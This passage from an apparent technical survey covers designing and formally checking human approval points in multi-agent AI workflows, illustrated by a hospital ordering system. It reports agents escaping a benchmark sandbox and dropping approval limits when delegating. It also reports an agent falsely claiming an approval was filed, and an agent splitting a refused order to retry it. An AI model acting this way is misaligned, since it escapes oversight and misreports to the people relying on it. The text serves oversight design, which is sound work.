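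### Approvals that go stale

An approval is stale if the circumstances that justified it change before the action takes effect. Suppose the pharmacist accepts a substitution at 09:00 because the usual drug has run out. A delivery of the usual drug arrives at 09:40. At 10:00 the ordering agent still has a valid approval and changes the prescribing system, although the substitution is no longer needed.

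Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security warnings from three agent products, all for faults that developers have since fixed. In five of them, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did. The count doesn't measure how common either fault is. In Santos-Grueiro's own tests, agents that received no signal of a change mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. *Approved Too Late* (2026) describes the same problem in approvals given by a language model, whose correct judgement can become wrong by the time the system applies it.

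The obvious remedy is to check again just before the action, but this check can block safe actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to put a data snapshot into use. An update for the auditors changes the snapshot's version number but not its quality. A failed validation also changes the version number, but it means the snapshot is no longer safe to use. Software that compares version numbers blocks the snapshot in both cases, whereas software that checks the relevant facts blocks it only after the failed validation.

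At the hospital, a version check would reject every approval if the supplier agent updates a price in the entry every 30 minutes and the ordering agent acts an hour after the approval. The pharmacist would spend her 20 daily reviews on requests she had already answered. The software could avoid this by checking instead that the usual drug is still out of stock, that both strengths are unchanged and that no recall has begun. But the designer has to list those facts in advance, and the software will ignore any that are left out. Making approvals expire after a few hours would limit the damage from omissions.

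MAST can't show how often agents interfere with each other in this way. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 MAST runs for one type of error that occurs when agents use shared data at the same time, and found none. According to the paper, this is because MAST records conversations and tool calls, while these errors appear in the history of reads and writes to shared data. A hospital that wants to know its own rate has to log that history.

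### Control points as a cut in the workflow graph

All these errors travel along the lines of the workflow graph, so designers can check whether their control points form a cut, meaning that every path from a source of error to a harmful effect passes through at least one of them. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define when approvals cover a workflow. One approval step is enough if it lies on every path to the action. Otherwise, each branch needs a suitable step of its own.

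The hospital's graph is an invented example. The three parallel agents write to the shared record. The ordering agent reads it, then places orders, changes substitutions and sends emails.

| Source of the error | Where a person checks | Is it a cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, supplier or substitution agent | The shared record | Yes |
| Ordering agent | The shared record | No, the error arises after the check |
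| Ordering agent | Its orders, substitutions and emails | Yes |
| Supplier agent, if it can contact suppliers directly | The shared record | No, its messages never enter the record |

A check of the shared record covers all three parallel agents with one control point. It can't catch an order for 4,000 vials when the record correctly lists 400, because the ordering agent makes that mistake after the check. Catching the ordering agent's own mistakes requires a control point at each of its three actions.

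Those three points would also lie on every path from the parallel agents, but checking the record takes less time. If the day's 200 orders depend on 30 new entries, reading the entries takes 90 minutes at 3 minutes each, while reading all the orders takes ten hours. Correcting an entry also corrects every order that uses it. The pharmacist has less than 90 minutes, but she could limit her check to the ten entries that give a new strength or pack size, which would take 30 minutes.

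Each such saving leaves a gap in the cut. Only orders of at least five times the usual quantity need the officer's approval, so a wrong order for twice the usual quantity crosses no control point. A designer should mark these paths on the graph as risks the hospital has accepted. Reviewers can also miss an error that does cross a control point, and a second review adds almost nothing if both reviewers rely on the same wrong strength.

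Some evidence suggests that an agent's position in the graph matters as much as this method assumes. Xie and colleagues planted errors in two frameworks where a supervising agent passes work to others. An error that began with the supervisor reached every agent. When it began with a worker, only 9.7% of agents adopted it in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In a system like this, checking the supervisor's instructions should take priority over checking any single worker's results.

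Designers can also easily check the wrong agent, because an agent that produces a bad result may only have inherited the error. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it from the changes in every agent's inputs and outputs. They found the right agent 43% of the time when they looked only at how much each agent's own behaviour had changed, and 77% of the time when they also accounted for what each agent had received from the others. They call the result exploratory, but a hospital could use a similar test before launch to find out which agent the errors start with.

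The channel in the last row of the table is the most dangerous because the designer may not know it exists. The supplier agent needs prices and might email suppliers to get them. Those emails would bypass both the shared record and the ordering agent, so the hospital would have to remove that channel or put a control point on it. Designers also can't assume that agents will use only the channels meant for them, so a specification must cover every channel agents could use. Krentsel and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and reached the internet.

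### Labels that pass from agent to agent

A person can't read every entry in the shared record, but the software can use information labels to pick out the entries she should check. If a medicine's strength comes from a catalogue and is labelled "unverified", the software can send any request that uses it to the pharmacist. Her confirmation can also cover later requests, as long as the strength doesn't change. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking where claims come from because errors spread when agents store unverified claims and reuse them.

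Summaries make this harder because they can drop doubts and sources. For example, the substitution agent might write "probably 5 mg, according to the 2019 catalogue", and the orchestrator might shorten it to "5 mg". The safest rule is to give a summary the most cautious label of anything that went into it. Software outside the summarizing agent should apply this rule, since an agent that drops the doubt could also drop the label.

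But a cautious label can end up on most summaries. If 5% of entries are unverified and a summary combines 20 entries, the chance that it contains at least one unverified entry is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Nearly two in three summaries would then require approval, and the label would no longer help the pharmacist find the doubtful figure.

Xie and colleagues avoid this by labelling individual claims. Their software sits between the agents and splits each message into claims. It passes on those that agree with confirmed facts and returns those that contradict them. The designer chooses whether the software forwards the remaining, unverified claims with a warning, checks them all, or checks only those from agents that combine or summarise other agents' work. In tests with planted errors, the system kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A language model made the judgements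 in those tests, so the hospital might still want the pharmacist to confirm a strength.

Approvals should also be stored as records that software can look up, rather than only stated in messages. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead agent found no approval where it should have been recorded. In another case, a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

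### Guarded Commits: checking the approval when the action takes effect

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a way to make such records binding. They observe that most systems keep approvals outside the workflow, as a click on a screen or a line in a log. The log may show that an approval was given, but the program that carries out the action can't verify that the approval was for that action.

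For a substitution in the hospital, their design would work like this:

1. At the start, the system fixes which version of the approval policy applies, and which earlier decisions it may use. It keeps all decisions in a ledger, a list that software can add to but not alter.
2. The workflow reaches a barrier, a step that stops it until there is a decision. The barrier specifies the action it protects, who may decide, what she may choose, and what evidence she must see.
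3. The pharmacist approves, edits or rejects the new entry. The ledger stores her decision together with her identity, the time and the exact evidence on her screen.
4. A separate program, the commit adapter, checks the ledger and then changes the prescribing system. Only the adapter has the password for that system, so the agent can't go around it.

The adapter goes ahead only if four conditions hold. The workflow must have passed a barrier that is valid for the path it took, so an approval on another branch doesn't count. The decision must belong to the policy and ledger state that the system fixed at the start. The entry must be identical to the one the pharmacist approved, or to her edited version. If the system reuses an old decision or applies an automatic rule, it must meet the requirements for doing so.

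This would stop an agent from changing the strength after her approval. It wouldn't stop the unnecessary substitution at 10:00, because none of the four conditions concerns the current stock. Santos-Grueiro's proposal is stricter here and requires the facts behind an approval to be current when the action takes effect. The hospital would need to add that check to the adapter. It would also need to extend the design to handle joint requests to the officer and the pharmacist, because Bindschaedler and colleagues allow only one decision-maker per barrier.

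The researchers haven't tested the design in a working system. In one experiment, they generated 999 artificial workflow plans. In some, a barrier was missing, of the wrong type or absent from some paths. Their software accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. This result is encouraging for the method of checking cuts, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and the software can't find a path that is missing from the plan.

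Another experiment used 271,035 records of past human decisions to estimate how many reviews the system could skip. The system could reuse an earlier decision when a new case matched the earlier one exactly on chosen features, such as source text and language pair. It could also apply simple rules, for example that changes to documentation need no review. "Disagreement" in the table is the share of all cases in which the system's decision differed from the person's.

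| Type of decision | Cases | Reviews skipped by reuse | Disagreement | Skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reuse saved almost no work on code, because the same change rarely comes up twice. It saved a lot on writing suggestions, but about 38% of the skipped reviews would have had a different result. The translation rule, which skipped review of short passages that had passed automatic checks, did worse, as people had decided differently on about 63% of those passages. Some disagreement may reflect taste, since two good translators can edit the same sentence differently. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't treat disagreement as a measure of error. They say a benefit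 of the design is that the ledger can trace the extra disagreement to one rule.

The hospital should be careful about reusing approvals. Last month's approval of the same two drugs will wrongly appear to be an exact match if a children's ward has since started using one of them and the list of features leaves out wards.

### One branch, the merged result or the plan

A person can step in before the agents split up, while they work separately, or after their results are combined. *The Ineliminable Anchor* uses the three groups of failures in MAST to derive similar places for human checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test of the finished work.

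| What the person approves | What she can catch | What she can't see yet |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the agents split up | A wrong goal, data source or limit | Wrong facts that the agents will find later |
| One branch | A specialist error, such as a wrong dose conversion | Whether the other branches make the result unnecessary or harmful |
| The merged result | Conflicts between branches and the combined effect | Sources and doubts that a summary has left out |

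Approving the plan takes the least time and can prevent the errors that spread furthest. If the plan tells all three agents to use last winter's consumption figures, they start with the kind of shared error that did the most damage in Yu and colleagues' study. But the pharmacist's conditions may not survive when the orchestrator divides up the work. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped or changed limits such as price ceilings and approval steps when they delegated tasks. The software should therefore keep the approved limits itself and check every action against them.

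Reviewing one branch before the results are merged can waste time. Suppose 12 drugs run short and the substitution agent proposes 12 replacements, while the supplier agent finds more of the usual drug for five of them. If the pharmacist reviews the substitution branch before the merge, she spends 36 minutes at three minutes each, including 15 minutes on replacements that aren't needed. If she waits for the merged result, she reviews only seven cases, which take 28 minutes even if the extra reading raises the time to four minutes each. Reviewing a branch before the merge makes more sense if the branch directly affects the outside world, as the supplier agent's emails might, or if the other agents will build a lot of work on its results.

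For most substitutions, it is best for her to approve the merged result, as long as she can open the original source of each strength and the adapter rechecks the facts before changing the entry. She doesn't need to approve a plan every morning, because on most days the agents follow the same one. The software can store the last plan she approved and ask her again only when the orchestrator wants to use a different data source, contact suppliers in a new way or relax a limit.

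## Implementing and verifying control points in software

The hospital's ordering agent can request 4,000 vials in a second, but the procurement officer may take two hours to answer. Meanwhile, the software has to hold the order, save what it needs to continue, find the right person, and make sure that only her decision releases it. Designers who have described this behaviour precisely can use other programs to check the description for mistakes before the hospital places a real order.

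### One request from start to finish

The request for 4,000 vials, ten times the usual order, could go through these steps:

1. Ordinary code compares the quantity with the limit of five times the usual order and holds the tool call.
2. The software saves the order as version 1, together with the agent's progress and the entries in the shared record that the order relies on.
3. The agent's work on this order pauses.
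4. The software looks up which procurement officer is on duty and sends her the request.
5. Her screen shows the usual quantity, the current stock and the expected use, with a link to the source of each figure.
6. She signs in and approves the order, corrects the quantity or refuses.
7. The software loads the saved order, confirms that it is the version she approved and that the facts behind her approval still hold, and places it once.
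8. The software records her name, her decision, the time, what her screen showed and the supplier's confirmation.

The software has to save the order before it sends the officer the approval request. If it sent the request first and then crashed, the officer could approve an order that the software had lost. The scientific agents in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) save the conversation and a copy of the workspace before any wait without a time limit, and only then announce that they have paused.

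Saved state also allows long waits. LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, has a function that interrupts the graph and a component, the checkpointer, that stores its state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a review can take hours or days because the program doesn't have to keep running while it waits. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) states that without the checkpointer, a paused case cannot finish because the software has no saved state to resume from.

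Resuming after a pause can repeat work because, as of version 1.0 (2025), LangGraph runs an interrupted step again from its first line when the answer arrives. If that step emailed the supplier before it paused, the supplier gets the email twice. The designer should therefore put the email in a separate step. A crash just after an order goes out can also lead to a duplicate, because the restarted software may have no record of the order. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends logging each outside action before it runs. The hospital can also give every order a unique number so that the purchasing system rejects duplicates.

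When an agent pauses for a person's answer, the agent that called it has to pause too. In *Research-Native by Construction*, each paused agent passes the request to the agent that called it until the request reaches a person. The person answers the request from the lowest agent in the chain first. If the software rejects the answer, that agent stays paused.

### Refusals, edits and silence

An approval step also needs defined behaviour for every other outcome. The hospital could use these rules:

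| What happens | What the software does | Mistake to test for |
|---|---|---|
| The officer refuses | Closes the request and gives the agent her reason | The agent splits the order in two and tries again |
| She changes 4,000 to 400 | Saves her text as version 2, repeats the automatic checks and places exactly that version | The agent rewrites the order from her comment and creates a version she never saw |
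| She doesn't answer within two hours | Sends the request to the pharmacist | The software treats silence as approval |
| No officer is on duty | Sends the request to the pharmacist at once | The order waits two hours for somebody who is on holiday |
| Somebody presses "stop" during the wait | Cancels the request | A click on "approve" an hour later still places the order |

Designers can easily mistake resumed work for approved work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause by its saved state, a condition that ends it and an optional time limit. Work resumes when the condition is met or the time runs out. If the condition was met, later checks receive proof of it. The hospital's software must require that proof before it places an order, because otherwise an order that nobody had reviewed would go out as soon as the time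 limit passed.

A person's absence is easier to handle if the software can detect it. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a way for a program to check whether anyone is attending to a particular pause, so that an agent with no one to answer it can stop spending money. The hospital could use the duty roster and the officer's sign-in for this, though neither shows that she is looking at the screen.

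The software should also distinguish refusing an action from stopping the session. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, returns one kind of error to the agent's code when an action is refused and another when the session is stopped while waiting for approval, because the approval no longer matters. A stopped session can't start again. The framework's pause function works only when the agent's code reaches a point where it checks for a pause. An agent in the middle of a long routine would carry on until then, so the hospital still needs a control outside the agent that can block its tool calls.

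Even developers who write such rules down may not follow all of them. Joshi listed 30 decisions that the software around an agent has to make, then checked their own program against the list. The program passed 11 items, failed 14 and was not tested on five, including the one on approval requests. It failed the item on stopping even though it had passed a test of that item's main rule, that no new tool call starts after a stop. Joshi was the only assessor, so the counts are weak evidence about other products, but the results suggest that testing the main case is not enough.

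### Separate steps or one shared service

Designers can write the approval into each workflow. *From Intent to Execution* (Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues, 2026) describes Cisco software that assembles teams of agents and can place human steps in the graph it builds. Anyone who reads the graph can see where the person acts. However, approvals written this way are harder to keep consistent when an organisation has many workflows. If the hospital adds agents that order laboratory supplies and equipment, and later lowers the officer's limit from five times to three times the usual quantity, somebody has to change three programs and might miss one.

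The shared layer that Edward Cheng and Jeshua Cheng propose in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* would avoid this. It is a separate service that finds the person, delivers the request and returns the decision. Four questions define each human step:

| Question | What it settles | The hospital's answer for large orders |
|---|---|---|
| When? | The condition for involving a person | At least five times the usual quantity |
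| Who? | The role, which the service matches to a person at the time | The procurement officer on duty |
| What? | What that person can do | Approve, correct or refuse |
| Where? | The channel that carries the request | The purchasing screen, or a text message if stock is very low |

The agent's software needs only two operations. The first submits a request with the proposed action, the relevant facts and a set of criteria, which Cheng and Cheng call a rubric. The service applies the criteria and either decides automatically or asks a person. Possible results include approve, reject and defer. The second operation retrieves the result. The software can call it repeatedly until there is an answer, which works even on a computer that accepts no incoming connections. To avoid repeated calls, the software can instead give the service an address where it should send the decision.

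The result also shows whether a person or an automatic process made the decision. The hospital should check this for substitutions, because an automatic "approve" doesn't meet its requirement that a pharmacist decide.

Cheng and Cheng allow the caller to supply both the facts and the criteria, a weakness the hospital would need to fix. If the ordering agent wrongly reported the usual quantity as 4,000, the service would treat the order as ordinary and involve nobody. The service should hold the limits itself and read the usual quantity from the pharmacy's records. Their design allows the service to fetch facts from other systems.

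Cheng and Cheng claim that moving oversight out of individual applications into a shared service makes it more consistent and easier to reuse. They argue by analogy with databases and workflow engines, which developers also moved out of individual applications. This is plausible, but they report no measurements and don't test whether the change saves work or prevents errors. A shared service also creates a new risk, because every approval in the hospital stops if it fails. Some approvals don't need either design. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* recommends an ordinary queue or ticket system if the workflow has nothing left to do after the decision.

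A shared service may handle questions as well as approvals. *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for personal agents, sends both through one component and returns the person's answer to a question as if it were the result of a tool call. This is convenient, but the software has to store the two kinds of answer differently, because the officer has not approved an order if she only names a preferred supplier when the agent asks.

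### Who can ask for a review

*Agent-Native Applications* allows the specification, an agent or the orchestrator to start a review. Each can catch cases that the others miss:

| Who starts the review | Hospital example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification | Any change to a substitution | It doesn't depend on a model's judgement | It covers only conditions that designers thought of |
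| An agent | Two sources give different strengths for a vial | It can raise a doubt that nobody foresaw | An agent that is wrong but confident doesn't ask |
| The orchestrator | Eight orders for the same drug in a day | It has information from several agents | It may notice the pattern after some orders have gone out |

David Luo and Alberto Leon-Garcia enforce their specification with a layer between the agents and their tools. The layer allows each interaction, blocks it, removes or changes part of its content, or sends it to a person. The orchestrator may propose changes to the workflow while it runs, but a separate program with fixed rules first checks them against the specification. The orchestrator therefore can't remove the pharmacist's approval to save time.

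Luo and Leon-Garcia tested a prototype layer that enforces limits outside the agents, running it 50 times in each of three scenarios, one of them a supply chain. In half the runs, they showed every agent the descriptions of all the tools, including those it had no authority to use. Agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 forbidden actions in the three scenarios. The layer refused them all, though it can refuse only what its rules identify as forbidden. The results support enforcing limits outside the agents, although Luo and Leon-Garcia say that the counts are not a security evaluation.

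The prototype stopped for review about nine times per run in the supply-chain scenario, and a script approved every request. The prototype therefore shows that software can stop, collect a decision and record it, but not how well or how quickly a person would decide.

### What the reviewer receives

*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes two standard documents for people who supervise coding agents. An agent sends a consultation request pack when it needs a human decision to continue, and a merge-readiness pack when it submits code as ready to merge into the main program.

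The agent must ask for a consultation when a rule requires one, when its own checks raise a doubt it can't resolve, when its work keeps failing tests, or when it has used up its budget. The consultation pack sets out one decision, the options with their advantages and drawbacks, the agent's recommendation, and the kind of expert who should answer.

In the worked example, an agent has to limit customers of a web service to 100 requests a minute. Its instructions specify a database for the counts, but include a warning that copies of this database lag about 50 milliseconds behind each other. For payments, even this delay could let extra requests through. The agent offers two solutions, estimated to take two and four hours. A person chooses the four-hour solution, which makes the copies confirm every update, and accepts the remaining risk of losing data if a server fails. The system stores the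 decision under its own version number, and the finished work refers to that number.

The merge-readiness pack contains evidence on five points:

- whether the change does everything the instructions asked for
- how the agent tested it, including the test plan as well as the results
- whether other developers will be able to maintain the code
- why the agent chose this approach
- which instructions, tools and human decisions led to the result.

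The test plan matters because faulty code can pass weak tests. Hassan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a coding benchmark in which 29.6% of apparently successful fixes were wrong or broke something else. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer still can't judge passing results without knowing what the tests covered.

The hospital could adapt the consultation pack for a shortage. The pharmacist would see that the usual 5 mg vials will run out in two days, that 10 mg vials are available today but require half the volume, and that another maker can deliver 5 mg vials in three days. Choosing between these options in three minutes is easier than answering an open question. But the agent selects the options and may leave out the best one, such as borrowing two days' stock from another hospital. So the pack should let her write her own answer, and the software should add the strengths and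 stock levels from the hospital's records.

Hassan and colleagues describe their work as a vision and don't test whether these packs help people make better decisions. They also acknowledge that passing the agent's own checks doesn't show that its work is correct.

### What frameworks and protocols provide

Developers rarely have to write the whole mechanism themselves. In LangGraph, an interrupt can show the reviewer a draft answer, its risk level and the relevant policy passages, and a resume command returns her approval and comments to the graph. The hospital still has to choose the reviewer, set time limits and check the version, because the interrupt and resume command don't do this.

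AutoGen, an open-source framework for teams of agents, gives each agent one of three settings for human input. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, explain that an agent set to "always" seeks input after every step, one set to "never" doesn't wait for input, and one set to "terminate" continues until it receives the command to end. If the developer has configured an automatic reply, however, an "always" agent may continue after a delay even though no human has responded.

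Protocols let programs from different developers communicate. The June 2025 version of MCP, which connects agents to tools, added a function called elicitation, which lets a tool's server ask the user for information during a task. The user can accept, decline or cancel, so the server can distinguish a refusal from a closed window. In Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, a task can have the status "input required". But the program that requested the task may be another agent, which could supply the input without consulting a person. If the wholesaler's agent asks the hospital's agent to confirm a stronger vial, the hospital's own software has to send that question to the pharmacist.

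Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no widely adopted protocol that covers the whole human step: how work pauses, what the reviewer sees, how software represents her decision and how work resumes. They mention one early proposal, Agent-to-Human. Until such a protocol is widely adopted, a hospital that switches frameworks will probably have to rebuild part of its approval process and check it again.

### A rule about the order of events

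Before they check a design, engineers have to write down what it must never do. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. For orders that need approval, the hospital's main rule is:

G ( place(o, v) → O approve(o, v) )

- G means "at every moment".
- place(o, v) means that the software sends version v of order o to the supplier.
- The arrow means "only if".
- O means "now or at some earlier moment".
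- approve(o, v) means that an authorised person approves that version.

In words, the software places a version of an order only if somebody has approved that same version. Suppose the officer corrects an order to 400 vials and approves it, but the agent then changes it back to 4,000 and tries to place it. The rule above blocks this because nobody approved the new version, whereas a rule that only required approval of the order would allow it.

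The rule has gaps of its own. The software could place an approved order twice without breaking it, so the hospital needs another rule against duplicates. A system that never places any orders also satisfies it. Engineers therefore add a rule that something must eventually happen:

G ( request(o, v) → F closed(o, v) )

F means "now or at some later moment". A request is closed when the software has placed the order, the reviewer has refused it, or the system has cancelled it. The first rule is a safety property and this one is a liveness property, as in Gaia.

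Luo and Leon-Garcia similarly describe permitted behaviour as a set of traces. A trace records what the application did in one run, including the agents' actions and the outcomes of reviews. A temporal rule defines the set without listing every trace, which is necessary because agents seldom do the same thing twice. In two of the prototype's three scenarios, 25 runs produced 25 different traces, and in the third, 25 runs produced 22.

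### How a model checker searches for mistakes

A model checker is a program that searches a simplified description of a system for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. The engineer describes the possible states, such as "waiting for the officer", and the steps that lead from one state to another. The checker starts from the first state, tries every possible next step, and records each new state it reaches. It repeats this from each new state until it finds a violation or no new states remain.

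The description can let the ordering agent attempt any tool call at any moment, so the engineer doesn't have to predict the language model's behaviour. If the rule still holds, the protection doesn't depend on whether the agent follows its instructions.

Suppose the first design marks a whole order as approved. The checker would report a violation in four steps:

1. The agent requests 400 vials in an order that needs approval.
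2. The officer approves.
3. The agent changes the quantity to 4,000.
4. The agent places the order.

The list of steps shows the programmer exactly how the failure happens. The designer can then attach the approval to the version and run the search again.

When the number of states is finite, the search covers runs of any length, unlike the Alloy check of the calendar agent. But the number of states grows quickly as orders are added. If one order can be in six states, ten independent orders can be in 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million. Engineers therefore usually check only two or three orders and, like Alloy users, rely on small cases to reveal most mistakes. Checking so few orders would miss a mistake in a limit that matters only after eight orders for the same drug.

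### When nobody answers

Model checkers also look for deadlocks, which are states with unfinished work and no possible next step. The hospital's requirement for large orders allows one. An unanswered request goes to the pharmacist after two hours, but the requirement doesn't specify what happens if she doesn't answer either, so if both people are away, the order waits forever.

The checker finds this deadlock only if the model allows reviewers to be away. If the engineer assumes that a reviewer can answer at any time, there is always a possible next step, so the checker reports no deadlock even for a run in which nobody ever answers. Checking that every request eventually closes would still catch the problem, unless the engineer also assumed that someone always answers eventually. The hospital could fix the design by calling an on-call manager and, after another hour, closing the request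 and reporting a shortage. The checker can confirm that the request now closes, but the hospital has to judge whether closing it this way is safe.

Two sensible rules can also block each other. The hospital might hold the order for a replacement drug until the pharmacist accepts the substitution, to avoid an unwanted delivery. It might also prevent her from accepting until the drug reaches the wards, so that nobody prescribes a drug that isn't there. With both rules in place, she can never accept the drug and the order is never released. A model checker would find this deadlock in a few steps. One solution is to split the approval in two. The pharmacist first accepts the drug, which releases the order, and the prescribing system changes only after the delivery arrives.

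These models usually leave out the length of a delay and allow a time limit to run out at any point during the wait. The engineer needs a model with clocks to catch a problem such as the late deadline in the hazard analysis, and that model takes more work to build and check.

### Can every case finish?

Workflow nets, which Wil van der Aalst developed in the 1990s, are another way to check whether cases get stuck. They are a kind of Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as steps happen. A workflow net has one starting place and one final place, and every step lies on a path between them. Each case begins with one token at the start. If two people work on the case in parallel, the token becomes two, and a later step waits for both.

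A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions:

- From every state a case can reach, it is still possible to finish.
- When a case finishes, no tokens remain elsewhere.
- Every step can happen in at least one run.

Suppose an unusually large order for a new drug needs the officer to approve the price and the pharmacist to approve the dose, and the officer refuses. If her refusal only ends her branch, the step that joins the two branches waits forever for her token, which breaks the first condition. If it instead sends the whole case to the final place, the pharmacist's token remains, which breaks the second condition, and the pharmacist would spend three minutes checking the dose for a cancelled order. The refusal should therefore also withdraw the request to the pharmacist.

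The third condition identifies control points that can never operate. For example, if the system cancels every unanswered request after two hours, a step that alerts the deputy after four hours will never run, even though it appears on the diagram.

Software can test all three conditions together. It adds a step that returns a token from the final place to the start, then checks that tokens can't accumulate without limit and that every step can always become possible again. Van der Aalst proved that a workflow net is sound exactly when this extended net passes both checks.

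Soundness means only that a case can finish. A net in which the officer could answer is sound even if she never does, so the hospital also needs the check for absent reviewers. Basic workflow nets also don't record an order's contents, so they can't be used to detect that an approval was given for a different version.

### What the checks leave out

Like the Alloy check, all these methods examine a model of the workflow, and the model doesn't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones. The methods also don't test whether the agent converted the dose correctly.

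The code may also differ from the formal model, for example because the engineer left out the supplier agent's own email account. The hospital can reduce this risk by testing the real software with a script in place of the language model. Joshi uses this technique because a script can produce the same awkward tool calls every time. Testers could make the script request a forbidden order or change an approved one, or they could shut down the server between the officer's click and the order. They can also check the running system's log against the same temporal rules, which would reveal a violation that did not appear in the formal model, though perhaps only after the order had gone out.

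### Reading the code for signs of autonomy

An outside reviewer may have the program but no model of it. Cihon and colleagues tried to judge the autonomy of agent systems without running them, by reading the orchestration code that connects the agents, tools and people. This costs less than running the agents on test tasks and avoids the risk that they do damage.

Five attributes were each scored as lower, middle or higher autonomy, mostly from particular settings in AutoGen. An agent that can run any code scores higher than one restricted to specific tools, and an agent that never asks for human input scores higher than one that always does. The other three attributes were how well the system is isolated from its surroundings, whether the agents' exchanges have a limit, and what users can see of the agents' work.

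Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Seven received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. Eight received the highest score for the actions they can take. The sample is small and includes some of the most popular projects, so it doesn't represent agent software in general. AutoGen applications may also have changed since early 2025.

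The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions, because developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's settings don't show. This is a serious weakness when looking for missing control points, since the most dangerous action may be in one of those tools.

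A single score can also fail to show which part of a system involves a person. Dream Team, one of the ten applications, received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, although Cihon and colleagues write that one of its agents requires a person. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

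The method showed that developers mostly keep a framework's default settings. One exception, the project Composio, consistently ran code outside the protected environment that AutoGen provides by default. If most developers don't change the defaults, a framework that blocks irreversible actions until somebody approves them could protect many systems whose designers never thought about control points.

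For the hospital, a narrower inspection would be more useful than an autonomy score. A reviewer could search the code for every use of the prescribing system's password and check that each one comes after the pharmacist's approval. She could then look for automatic replies, missing time limits and tools that send email. The stock agent can safely run with human input set to "never", because it only reads stock levels and writes to the shared record. If the ordering agent has the same setting, she should find out what else stops an unapproved order.

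## Testing whether people can supervise at the chosen points

To find out whether the pharmacist would catch a wrong dose in three minutes, the hospital has to watch her try, because formal checks can't show this. It can run this test before the system goes live by giving her realistic requests that contain known errors.

### What a control point assumes about the reviewer

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology lab that evaluates AI agents, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can intervene in time only if they know the system well enough, can observe enough of its actions and have meaningful control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They also argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

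For the hospital's approvals, this comes down to five assumptions, each of which can turn out to be false:

| The design assumes that the reviewer has | How this could fail in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Time | Eight urgent requests arrive in the last 15 minutes of the pharmacist's hour |
| Knowledge | The deputy has never worked with children and doesn't know their usual doses |
| Information | The screen shows the new strength but not how a ward measures the dose |
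| Authority | A manager routinely overrules refusals |
| A real alternative to approving | The wards have two hours' stock left, so a refusal leaves patients without the drug |

Designers can easily overlook that a reviewer needs a real alternative to approving, because the "refuse" button works. If refusing always causes a shortage, the pharmacist will probably approve doubtful substitutions, and more training won't change that. She needs another option, such as borrowing stock from a nearby hospital. Her employer can also take that alternative away by judging her on how fast she clears the queue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

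A better agent can make the reviewer's job harder. Passi and Singh note that people become complacent when an agent is nearly always right. If 2% of requests are wrong, a pharmacist who reviews 20 a day gets a wrong one about every two and a half days. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, she gets one about every 25 days and has to read 499 correct requests for each wrong one.

### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

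Automation bias can affect even the first request of the day. People are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its suggestion before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own answer first. The pharmacist would convert the dose herself before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

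Approval fatigue sets in later, after dozens of harmless requests, even if the reviewer was careful at the start.

Loss of skill takes even longer to develop. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in. The cases that still need a person are often rare and difficult, so operators get little practice at them. In the hospital, a pharmacist who has let the agent convert doses for two years would have to take over the conversions when a factory closes and the agent's figures make no sense.

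Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and training comes to favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over correct plans.

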